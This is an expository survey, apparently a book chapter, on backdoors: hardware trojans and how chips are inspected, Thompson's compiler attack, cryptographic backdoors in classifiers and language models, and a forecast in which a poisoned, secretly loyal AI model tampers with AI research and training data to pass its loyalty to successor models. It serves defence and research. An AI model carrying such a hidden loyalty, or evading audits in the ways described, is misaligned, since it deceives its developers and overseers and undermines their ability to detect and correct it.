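The circuit supplied only a trigger and a hiding place, and the payload came over the network. An attacker could therefore send a different payload years later, much as the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor could have sent any command.

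King and colleagues ran the processor on a chip with reconfigurable circuits rather than having a foundry make it. Using standard design software, they found that the added circuits didn't slow the processor's clock. They also ran ordinary programs while an attacker logged in and stole the password file. The attack slowed the programs by 1.34 per cent on average if the attacker used the backdoor, and by 1.32 per cent if the attacker used the real password. Leaving the hidden program on all the time slowed them by 13 per cent, which a user as attentive as Freund might well have noticed.

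### A change that adds no parts

Adding 1,341 gates to a finished layout is much harder, because the attacker needs space for them and wires to connect them. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, describes Trojans that need no added gates or wires.

Manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts. Doping is either p-type or n-type, and a transistor works because regions of each type meet in the right places. Becker and colleagues switched the type in parts of a few transistors. In an inverter, a gate that outputs 1 for 0 and 0 for 1, this change makes one transistor permanently connect the output to the supply voltage and stops the other from connecting it to ground. The gate then always outputs 1, although its wires and visible shapes are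 unchanged.

To show that a gate stuck at 1 can serve as a backdoor, the researchers used a random-number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator stores two secret 128-bit numbers, *K* and *c*, and encrypts *c* with *K* to produce each random number. The trojan fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker has chosen. The output can then take only 2ⁿ values instead of 2¹²⁸. With *n* = 32, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly.

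With *n* = 32, the output passed the standard statistical tests published by NIST, because the encryption step scrambles its input so thoroughly that the results look random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed values. The same weakness of output testing helped hide the intruders' constant at Juniper.

Intel's design also includes a self-test, which feeds the generator a known input whenever the chip starts and reduces the result to a 32-bit checksum. To pass it, the attacker tries different fixed values in a simulation until one gives the expected checksum, which takes a few billion attempts. The intruders at Juniper instead changed the expected answer to fit their constant. Intel's self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.

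With *n* = 32, the attacker has to fix 128 + 96 = 224 flip-flops. This changes 4 of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop, or 896 in total, and adds none. In another example, the researchers altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the secret key to someone who knew how to read it. The common power-measurement attacks they tried worked no better than before.

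These results came from layouts and simulations, not from manufactured chips. The method also limits the attacker to circuits that are already there, which makes a complicated trigger hard to build.

### A capacitor as a trigger

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) wanted a trojan that was small enough for a foundry to add but still had a good trigger. A trigger that waits for a long series of events normally needs a digital counter, and the one they designed for comparison took 91 cells. They replaced it with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a few transistors, all fitting into roughly the space of one large cell.

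They targeted the privilege bit in an open-source processor called the OR1200. This bit is 0 while an ordinary program runs and 1 while the operating system runs. They attached the trigger to a wire whose value changes when a program divides by zero, which ordinary programs rarely do.

Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one. The larger capacitor's voltage rises by

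Δ*V* = *C*ₛ × (*V* − *V*₀) / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₗ)

where *C*ₛ and *C*ₗ are the sizes of the small and large capacitors, *V* is the supply voltage and *V*₀ is the large capacitor's voltage before the switch. Suppose the large one is nine times the size of the small one. Each switch then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Without leakage, the large capacitor would reach 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, after seven switches.

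But charge constantly leaks away, so if a program divides by zero only occasionally, the voltage falls back before it does so again. An attacker's program that divides by zero in a tight loop pushes the voltage past a threshold, and the circuit sets the privilege bit to 1. This gives the program, which began with no special rights, full control. A few microseconds after the loop stops, the capacitor has drained and the trigger can be used again.

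Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured and tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The attack worked on every chip at every temperature. On average, the trigger needed about 7 to 14 switches, depending on its design and how fast the wire switched. Five ordinary test programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, never activated the trigger.

Five programs are a small sample, and some badly written program probably does divide by zero in a loop. The researchers point out that accidental activation might not matter much, since a harmless program wouldn't try to use its new privileges. They also built a trigger that requires two wires to switch in turn, which is even less likely to happen by chance.

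The added circuits took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. The foundry attacker's hardest task would be to find the right parts of the layout, because the layout file doesn't label them. Yang and colleagues found the privilege bit without labels. In a simulation, they ran programs that should change the bit at known moments and looked for the flip-flop that changed at exactly those moments.

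### Why a rare trigger escapes testing

Manufacturers routinely feed inputs into new chips and check that the outputs are right. This logic testing needs no clean chip for comparison, only a correct description of what the chip should do. It works well for defects, which tend to disturb normal operation, but it can miss a trojan that has no effect until someone supplies its trigger.

Suppose the trigger is one particular pattern of *k* bits, and a tester tries *N* random patterns. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once is

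1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ

which is close to *N*/2ᵏ as long as *N* is much smaller than 2ᵏ. At a billion tests per second, a tester has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting a 32-bit trigger within ten seconds. With a 64-bit trigger, a full year of testing gives a chance of about 0.17 per cent, or 1 in 600. The attacker pays for the extra 32 bits with a few more gates, while the tester's work grows about four billion times.

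Many triggers also depend on the order of events, so the tester would have to try sequences. King and colleagues counted the possible internal states of a modest processor with 16 registers of 32 bits and two small caches. The registers and caches together hold 655,872 bits, which gives 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² states.

Testers usually choose inputs to exercise every gate in the design, including those that seldom switch. But a trojan added at the foundry isn't in the design, as Becker and colleagues point out, so the software that generates the tests doesn't target it. Testers might still activate A2 by running long loops of unusual instructions. They would need some luck in choosing the instructions, and would also have to check whether an unprivileged program had gained privileges.

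### Measuring power and timing

Inspectors may be able to detect a trojan even while it is inactive, because it uses a little electricity and may slow down the wires it is attached to. They can measure a chip's power consumption, timing, heat or radio emissions, which engineers call side channels, and compare them with those of a golden reference. This works only if they have a clean chip to use as the reference and the trojan's effect is larger than the normal differences between chips and the measurement noise.

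According to Becker and colleagues, these methods typically miss a trojan more than about 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. King's larger trojan added about one gate for every 1,300 in the processor, so it might have been detectable. In a processor with a billion gates, the same trojan would be about a millionth of the gates. King and colleagues add that attackers could use known techniques to even out the trojan's power consumption.

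A2 is well below the limit. Yang and colleagues estimated that its trigger used at most half a microwatt, even during an attack. The processor used about 20 milliwatts while running a program, some 40,000 times as much, and the measured averages varied by up to 3 microwatts anyway. The trigger also delayed the signal on the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 trillionths of a second, while each cycle of the processor's clock lasted roughly 4 billionths of a second.

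Designers can build extra sensors into a chip to make such measurements easier, but whoever alters the rest of the chip can alter the sensors too.

### Checking the design before manufacture

King's larger trojan added 117 lines to about 11,200 lines of design code, and a careful reader could have found them. Engineers can also try formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property, for example that no sequence of inputs gives an ordinary program access to the operating system's memory. Such a proof covers every possible trigger, so the calculation about rare triggers doesn't apply.

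Checking a design for a property requires someone to think of the property and state it correctly. Engineers also need readable code for the whole design, including the purchased blocks, and design software that translates the code faithfully. No check of the design can detect a change made later at the foundry. People who read the XZ Utils repository had the same problem, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive.

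### Taking the chip apart

To check what the foundry made, inspectors can remove a chip's layers, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the photographs with the layout file or with pictures of a clean chip. This reliably finds added wires and transistors, but Becker and colleagues designed their trojan to evade it. They argued that if inspectors can't see the doping, they can't establish that any chip is clean, which leaves most other detection methods without a clean chip for comparison.

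Within a year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that the doping was visible. They examined a chip whose makers had used doping in the same way but legitimately, to stop competitors from copying a circuit. After grinding the chip down to the layer where the wires meet the silicon, they could tell all four combinations of doping apart in microscope images.

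The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, leaving it positively charged. If the doping lets new electrons flow in easily from the surrounding silicon, most of the charge disappears and the spot looks bright. If the doping blocks the flow, the charge remains and pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so the spot looks dark.

To see the doping, Sugawara and colleagues needed up to four times the usual magnification, and therefore up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of wiring. Their chip was also made with an older, coarser 180-nanometre process (the number is a rough label for the size of a chip's features). Becker and colleagues had already conceded that a special setup might reveal the doping, but thought it impractical for a chip with millions of transistors. They may still be right about routine inspection of modern chips.

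### The Bochum experiment

The best measurement of how well imaging detects alterations is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Bochum and Louvain. The researchers used four real chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. A red team planted changes, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so the researcher Thorben Moos altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He had designed the chips for his doctorate and still had the files. To the blue team, the mismatch between the files and the chips looked exactly as if a foundry had departed from the design.

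The red team made ten changes per chip. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed filler, which only occupies unused space. This imitated an attacker who adds cells. In the other six, the chip and the file had different working cells, which imitated an attacker who replaces cells. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of the cells.

The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the layout file and cropped out an image of each cell. It then looked for electrical contacts where there should have been only filler, and compared every working cell with a reference picture of the same type of cell.

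| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In total, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, 161 of which came from dust or debris on the chip. Only about one alarm in 15 was genuine. That would be very poor for a tool that checked every software update, but it hardly matters here because an expert can look through 554 pictures in a reasonable time.

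Imaging and computing together took between 26 and 58 hours per chip. King and colleagues had cited up to a week and $250,000 to reverse-engineer a single chip completely. The Bochum team's task was easier because they only had to compare the chip with its layout file, which most chip buyers don't have.

The method also destroys the chip, so testers can check only a sample, and whether that is enough depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If someone at the foundry alters the masks, the stencils used to make all the chips of one design, every chip has the trojan and one sample is enough. If a distributor swaps in altered chips for 1 per cent of a delivery, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten samples will miss them all.

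### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues suspected that they missed the three changes on the 28-nanometre chip partly because their images were poor. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the researchers hoped that a better microscope, a clean room and machine learning would solve the problem. They made all their images and files public, so others could check their work.

Dorschel and colleagues did so in 2026 and found that better images would only partly help. To reduce noise, they combined images of up to 50 copies of each type of cell and recorded where its electrical contacts were. They then scored how much the contact patterns differed between every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average score was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the newest.

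Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 0, as did one pair each in the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries. Many of the closest matches had opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. A sharper picture can't help an inspector tell a pair apart if their contacts really are in the same places.

An attacker who knows about these pairs needs to make very few changes. Dorschel and colleagues made complete layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core, with the 65- and 28-nanometre libraries. They could make the privilege check always pass by swapping three cells in one layout, or two in the other, without moving any wires.

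The researchers didn't manufacture this backdoor. It has no trigger, so every program has full privileges all the time, and a tester who ran an ordinary program and tried to read protected memory would discover it at once. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and expect that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps, each of which would give inspectors another chance to find it.

The study's new method of comparing contacts found all 40 of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms than the old method on three of the four chips. Designers can also avoid the cells that have a twin. In the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, leaving out these nine cell types increased the area by only 0.013 per cent and power use by only 0.022 per cent. A foundry attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

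### What a clean reference can't settle

Both studies assume that the layout file is clean. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude dishonest employees at the design company, compromised design software and malicious blocks bought from suppliers. If King's trojan had been in the design code, the layout would have contained it too. The finished chip would have matched that layout, and even a flawless inspection would have found no differences.

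Imaging therefore shows whether the foundry built what the layout file specified. To trust the chip, a buyer also needs checks on the design that cover everyone who contributed to it. A buyer who has neither the layout nor the design code can only use logic tests and measurements, the methods that a small trojan with a rare trigger evades most easily. AI models lack even a reference like the layout file, since nobody has a clean model to compare them with.

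### Machine learning on both sides

Several groups have trained neural networks to recognise cells and contacts in microscope images. Dorschel and colleagues describe an approach in which designers build specially protected cells into the chip. The detection software can learn from these what clean cells look like, so inspectors don't need a separate clean chip.

Such software may handle dust and uneven lighting better, but it seems unlikely to be decisive. The method that found all 40 changes in the Bochum chips used geometry and statistics rather than a neural network. Training also can't help software distinguish two cells that look identical in the images.

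Attackers can automate their work too. In 2022 Gohil and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, to design trojans that evade existing detection methods. This is another reason to test detectors on more than randomly placed trojans, the only kind used in the original Bochum study.

### A backdoor key in contactless cards

The closest thing to a hardware trojan in real-world use may be a backdoor in the FM11RF08S, a chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics introduced in 2020. Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab reported the backdoor in August 2024. The chip is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a widely used type of contactless card that opens hotel rooms and office doors, among other things. Each section of the card has its own secret keys, which a reader needs to use the data.

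Teuwen noticed that the card responded to undocumented login commands, which accepted a key he didn't know. He recovered this key using a new attack he had just developed on the card's encryption. The key is the same on all cards of this type. Anyone who has it and can spend a few minutes near a card can recover all the owner's keys and copy the card, even if the owner gave every card different keys.

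He didn't have to open the chip, because an unusual command was enough to reveal the backdoor. The key was only 48 bits long and every card used the same one, so breaking one card was enough to break them all. The designers of the XZ Utils backdoor had taken far more care to stop other people from using theirs.

Someone must have added the extra commands and the key deliberately, but nobody has publicly established why. They could be left over from factory testing, or intended for recovering locked cards, or for spying or theft. Teuwen found a similar backdoor with a different key in an older Fudan chip, on sale since at least 2007. That key also worked on some old cards from the European manufacturers NXP and Infineon. These findings make a recent Chinese intelligence operation a less natural explanation and suggest that the function may have come from a shared or copied design.

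The target also seems modest for a spy agency, because researchers had publicly broken the encryption of MIFARE Classic cards in 2008. But Fudan had designed the newer chip to resist the known attacks, and the backdoor defeated that protection. The function is a backdoor whatever its purpose, but calling it a hardware trojan would require evidence of malice, which is missing.

### Why confirmed cases are so rare

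Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, and Paar said the same in a lecture eight years later. One plausible reason is that attackers seldom need one, because they can alter software instead. A hardware trojan has to be designed for a particular chip, and mistakes in it can't be corrected after manufacture. By contrast, Tan repaired the XZ Utils backdoor within two weeks of its release, and the intruders at Juniper only had to replace a constant and the answer to a self-test.

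Some attackers would still have good reasons to tamper with hardware. A military chip may never connect to a network, and a trojan in it would survive every software update. King and colleagues expected governments and organised criminals to pay for such attacks if the target was valuable enough. They also mentioned a confirmed case from the Cold War, in which Russian agents intercepted typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to copy whatever the staff typed. The agents used the supply chain much as an attacker at a chip foundry would.

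Unauthorised chips do reach sensitive buyers. Becker and colleagues cite the chip broker VisionTech, which US authorities charged in 2010 with selling counterfeit chips. Many were meant for uses such as the brakes of high-speed trains and radar tracking in F-16 fighters. The sellers wanted money rather than access to these systems, but someone with altered chips could have used the same route.

Confirming a case is also hard, even after an investigator finds something odd. The investigator has to show that a circuit does something harmful, that it isn't a defect or a forgotten test function, and that somebody put it there on purpose. The extra commands in the Fudan cards are harmful and deliberate, but nobody has ruled out that they are a forgotten test function. With software, investigators can at least look at the history of changes, which is how they traced the XZ Utils backdoor to one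 account. A finished chip has no such history, and the companies that hold the design records have little reason to publish them.

The ease of attacking software is better evidence that hardware trojans are rare, at least in ordinary commercial chips, than the lack of confirmed cases. The evidence is much weaker for military equipment, where software attacks may be impossible and anyone who found a trojan would probably keep it secret.

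## Theory: when inspection and testing cannot find a backdoor

An inspector who compares a chip with its layout file has to trust the file. Similarly, programmers who check a program by reading its source code have to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine instructions a computer runs. Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed how a compromised compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean.

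### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, started from two facts. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra text its author wants. The compiler for the programming language C is itself written in C, so each version translates the next.

A compiler can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source. Thompson's harmless example was the symbol \v, which stands for a character called the vertical tab. A programmer first writes in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11, and compiles it. The next version of the source can then define \v as \v. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but the compiled compiler still contains it and copies it into each new version it compiles.

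The attack works in the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler's source that recognised the Unix login program. When the compiler translated that program, it inserted a backdoor that accepted a password Thompson knew as well as the user's own.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore added a second piece of code, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces whenever the compiler translated it.
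3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both pieces from the source.

After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean. Anyone who distrusted the compiler and rebuilt it from that source would have had to use the installed compiler, which would have put both pieces back.

Thompson had read of the possibility in an Air Force review of Multics, an older system. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the first public description to Paul Karger and Roger Schell in 1974. Wheeler also reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and that nobody detected it. Thompson had altered the tool that displays machine instructions in readable form so that it hid the extra code. Personal notes on the lecture, *Trusting Trust*, give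 a different account, in which a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes rely on online comments, so this is weak evidence. If this account is true, a small side effect exposed Thompson's backdoor, much as slow logins exposed the one in XZ Utils.

### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson's attack is hard to escape if there is only one compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test that uses a second one, an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. The tester does the following:

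1. Compile A's source with A, and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, the build isn't repeatable, and the tester has to fix that first.
2. Compile A's source with T. Call the result B. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as A does, since both come from the same source.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
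4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they turn the same source into the same output, and C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's code, C will lack it, because A was not used in steps 2 and 3.

The test assumes that T isn't compromised in the same way as A. T can have other backdoors, as long as they don't affect these steps. A compiler much older than A is a good choice for T, because its developers could hardly have planted a trigger for a program that didn't exist yet. T also has to interpret the programming language as A does, and A has to give the same output every time it gets the same input. An ordinary bug or a date stored in the output can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove sabotage.

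In his dissertation, Wheeler formally proves that the method works under these assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate backdoor.

A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. An attacker could also put malicious code into the source of version 2 and remove it from version 3. The source of version 3 would look clean, but if version 2 compiled it, the resulting program might still contain malicious code. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every release. The method wouldn't have detected the backdoor in XZ Utils, where an uncompromised compiler and linker correctly built what Tan's script gave them.

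### Backdoors that only a key holder can use

Anyone who found Thompson's password in the compiled login program could have used it. In the 1990s the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung studied backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, and called the subject kleptography.

Their main example is a device that generates a public key, which its owner gives to everyone, and a matching private key. A dishonest manufacturer could make the device encrypt the private key with the manufacturer's own public key and hide the result inside the owner's public key, which looks random anyway. The manufacturer can recover the private key from the owner's public key, but other people can't tell that public key from a normal one. As with the XZ Utils backdoor, the device contains only the manufacturer's public key, so someone who takes it apart and finds that key still can't use the backdoor.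 Dual_EC also gives access only to whoever knows *d*.

### What "undetectable" means for a trained model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of cryptography to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell applicants a guaranteed approval by telling them to make a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

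The formal definition compares two training procedures. One produces a normal classifier, and the other produces a backdoored classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's output on any input by changing the input slightly. An auditor receives a classifier and has to decide which procedure produced it. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the auditor says "backdoored" when the classifier is backdoored, and *p*₀ the probability that the auditor says "backdoored" when it is normal. An auditor who guesses at random has *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0. The backdoor is undetectable if this difference is negligible for every auditor with realistic computing power. The auditor sees only inputs and outputs in the black-box version of the definition, and also sees the weights in the white-box version.

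The black-box result applies to any classifier. The dishonest company adds a circuit that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the circuit flips the classifier's answer. Only the company can compute valid signatures, and they are so rare that an auditor who tries random inputs has practically no chance of finding one.

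A hardware trojan with a long trigger escapes random testing for the same reason, but someone who reads its circuit can usually work out the trigger. With the signature scheme, even an auditor who has all the weights and has seen other people's triggered inputs can't find a new input that sets off the backdoor. The auditor might still notice the signature-checking circuit, so the proof of undetectability covers only black-box tests. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

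### The narrower white-box result

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple, older type of model called Random Fourier Features. It has a layer of random vectors **g**₁, **g**₂ and so on, which training never changes. Training only sets the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. For an input **x**, the answer is yes or no depending on whether this sum is positive or negative:

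Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(**g**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ))

The numbers *b*ᵢ are random too. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector **k** and draws the vectors **g**ᵢ so that every **g**ᵢ · **k** is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding **k** to an input then turns each cosine by about half a circle, and

cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

For example, if *t* is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If **g**ᵢ · **k** is 3.5, then *t* becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

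The altered vectors look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can solve those lattice problems quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

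In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the first construction with standard scientific software. They ran statistical tests and found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. Their implementation shows that the method is practical for this type of model, but a handful of tests adds little to the proof of undetectability.

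In this attack, the trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm the client asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. Juniper's customers faced a similar risk from a constant someone else had chosen. The client could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, but the client would also need proof that the trainer used them.

The construction has two weaknesses. First, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get **k**. Second, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without **k** can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better, so **k** gives its owner no real advantage even though it is well hidden.

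### How far the theorems reach

These theorems prove that people can build some classifiers with backdoors that no realistic audit of the model will find, but not that every trained language model can hide a loyalty. In these constructions the backdoor only flips the classifier's answer, whereas a model with a broad secret loyalty would have to recognise opportunities and choose its own methods.

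The definition of undetectability also excludes the broadest loyalties, because a backdoor can pass black-box tests only if ordinary inputs almost never trigger it. A model that favours its principal in every conversation answers ordinary questions differently from an honest model, and enough testing could in principle reveal this. In practice, the auditor may not know how an honest model would have answered. A loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a password is much closer to what the theorems describe.

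The theorems also assume that the auditor can examine only the model. But investigators can also read a company's emails and access logs, or question its staff. Tests of Dual_EC's output could not reveal its weakness, but much of the evidence about the weakness's origin came from documents and interviews.

Several groups have tried to extend the white-box result to more realistic networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a version for deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The proof also requires a limit on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the backdoored network from an honest one. Whoever holds the backdoor's secret key can make large changes to an input that barely affect the network's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,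 other people provably can't find such changes.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved an undetectability result for ordinary image classifiers, including modern ones. But they compare the backdoored model with copies of the clean model that have random noise added to their weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such copies don't occur naturally. The criticism seems fair, because an auditor could reasonably ask why anyone had added the noise. Their own attack on image classifiers doesn't add noise, but they only conjecture that the attack is undetectable.

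### Extensions to language models

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, used obfuscation to extend the theory to language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models before releasing them, so an unreadable model isn't suspicious in itself. The form of obfuscation they need is far too slow for practical use, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

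In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Even someone who has the weights can't work out an input that sets off the backdoor. But according to Eggen and colleagues, the construction doesn't fully hide that a backdoor is there.

Both methods require much more control than data poisoning does. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning alone can't give an attacker this kind of protection. Suppose an attacker labels thousands of inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and training on them teaches a model a general rule for telling the two apart. A defender with the same number of labelled inputs can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. Any rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the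 attacker's model to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models classified 86 to 94 per cent of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85 to 93 per cent. In the other test, the trigger depended on a secret calculation on all 16 numbers, of a kind used in cryptography. Neither side's models did better than guessing.

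The argument assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. An auditor who has never seen the trigger must first find some. In another of Kaneko's experiments, a search tool found usable examples for simple triggers, but it was looking for inputs that produced a known response, and auditors usually don't know the response either. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers used in training, so it is more reassuring about outsiders who poison public data than about insiders at the company that trains the model.

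### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that an auditor can't find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their simplest example is an addition program that gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants 20 + 30 can pick a random number, say 7, and ask the program for 20 + 7, 30 − 7, and then the sum of the two results. The program never receives the original question. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this with different random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct.

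The same idea works for some models. If the true answers roughly follow a straight-line formula, a user can work out the answer for one input from the model's answers to several random ones. An attacker who has corrupted the model on only rare inputs can't control those answers. Proofs also cover polynomials and some yes-or-no functions, such as small decision trees. The method depends on knowing that the true answers have such a simple structure. Nobody has a comparable formula for the right answer to a request for legal advice or a computer program, so the method doesn't carry over directly to language models.

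The 2022 team had considered two other remedies. A user can add random noise to an input several times and average the answers, which neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it. A user can also train the model further to try to destroy the backdoor, but the team proved that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers and doesn't change under the standard training method. A buyer would presumably become suspicious if training had no effect, so this trick seems less useful in practice.

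*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise triggers as they arrive. With realistic limits on computing power, recognising triggers can be easier than learning the model's task from scratch, but it becomes impossible if the attacker can choose from a range of functions rich enough to include obfuscated programs.

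### Passing a loyalty to successor models

Thompson had to tamper with the compiler only once, and it then compromised its own successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a language model might do something similar. An attacker poisons the training data of a company's model to make the model secretly loyal. The company later relies on this model for nearly all of its AI research, and the model tampers with that research to give future models the same loyalty. In another version, a password activates the loyalty. An insider hides the password in the company's code, and copies of the model that read it pass it on to other copies.

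This is a forecast in what Forethought calls a rough research note. The note argues that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

As with Thompson's compiler, the original attacker needs access only once, and might have left the company before anyone builds the most dangerous model. But the compiler inserted an exact copy of its malicious code, while a loyal model without direct access to its successor's weights would have to pass on its loyalty through training. It could add examples, change the training code or skew the grading of the new model's answers. Because training doesn't make exact copies, the loyalty might weaken or change from one generation to the next.

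In another way, a loyal model could be more robust than the compiler. Thompson's backdoor looked for fixed patterns in the source code. Wheeler points out that if programmers change the source code enough, the backdoor can fail to recognize it, and the next compiler will be clean. A capable model could notice that the company had changed its training methods and adjust its own methods in response.

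Thompson's attack left no trace in the source code, but a model that poisons its successor's training data leaves the poisoned examples behind. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. This would help less if the examples looked harmless. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a preference from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to that preference. Forethought suggests that attackers might use improved versions of this. If they could pass on a loyalty this way, the attack would be much more like Thompson's, because people could read all of the new model's training data and find nothing wrong.

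Wheeler's test doesn't transfer well to AI models, because it relies on two untampered translations of the same compiler producing identical output from the same source. If a company had a second, unrelated model help to train the successor, the result would differ from the original even without a backdoor, so a mismatch would not be evidence of one. The company could instead repeat the original training run exactly, using the recorded data and random numbers. But if a loyal model had shaped that data, the repeat would reproduce the loyalty. An unrelated model could still review the data and code, and the attacker would then have to deceive or compromise both models. But the reviewer would catch only what it recognised as suspicious, whereas Wheeler's comparison reveals any difference.

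## Experiments: can a planted loyalty be found in an AI model?

Researchers have planted backdoors and loyalties in language models and then searched for them, to learn how much reviewers and auditors can catch in practice. Like inspectors of software and chips, they have examined what went into the models, tested how they behave, and looked inside them.

### Poisoned documents in the training text

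A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be impractical for the largest models.

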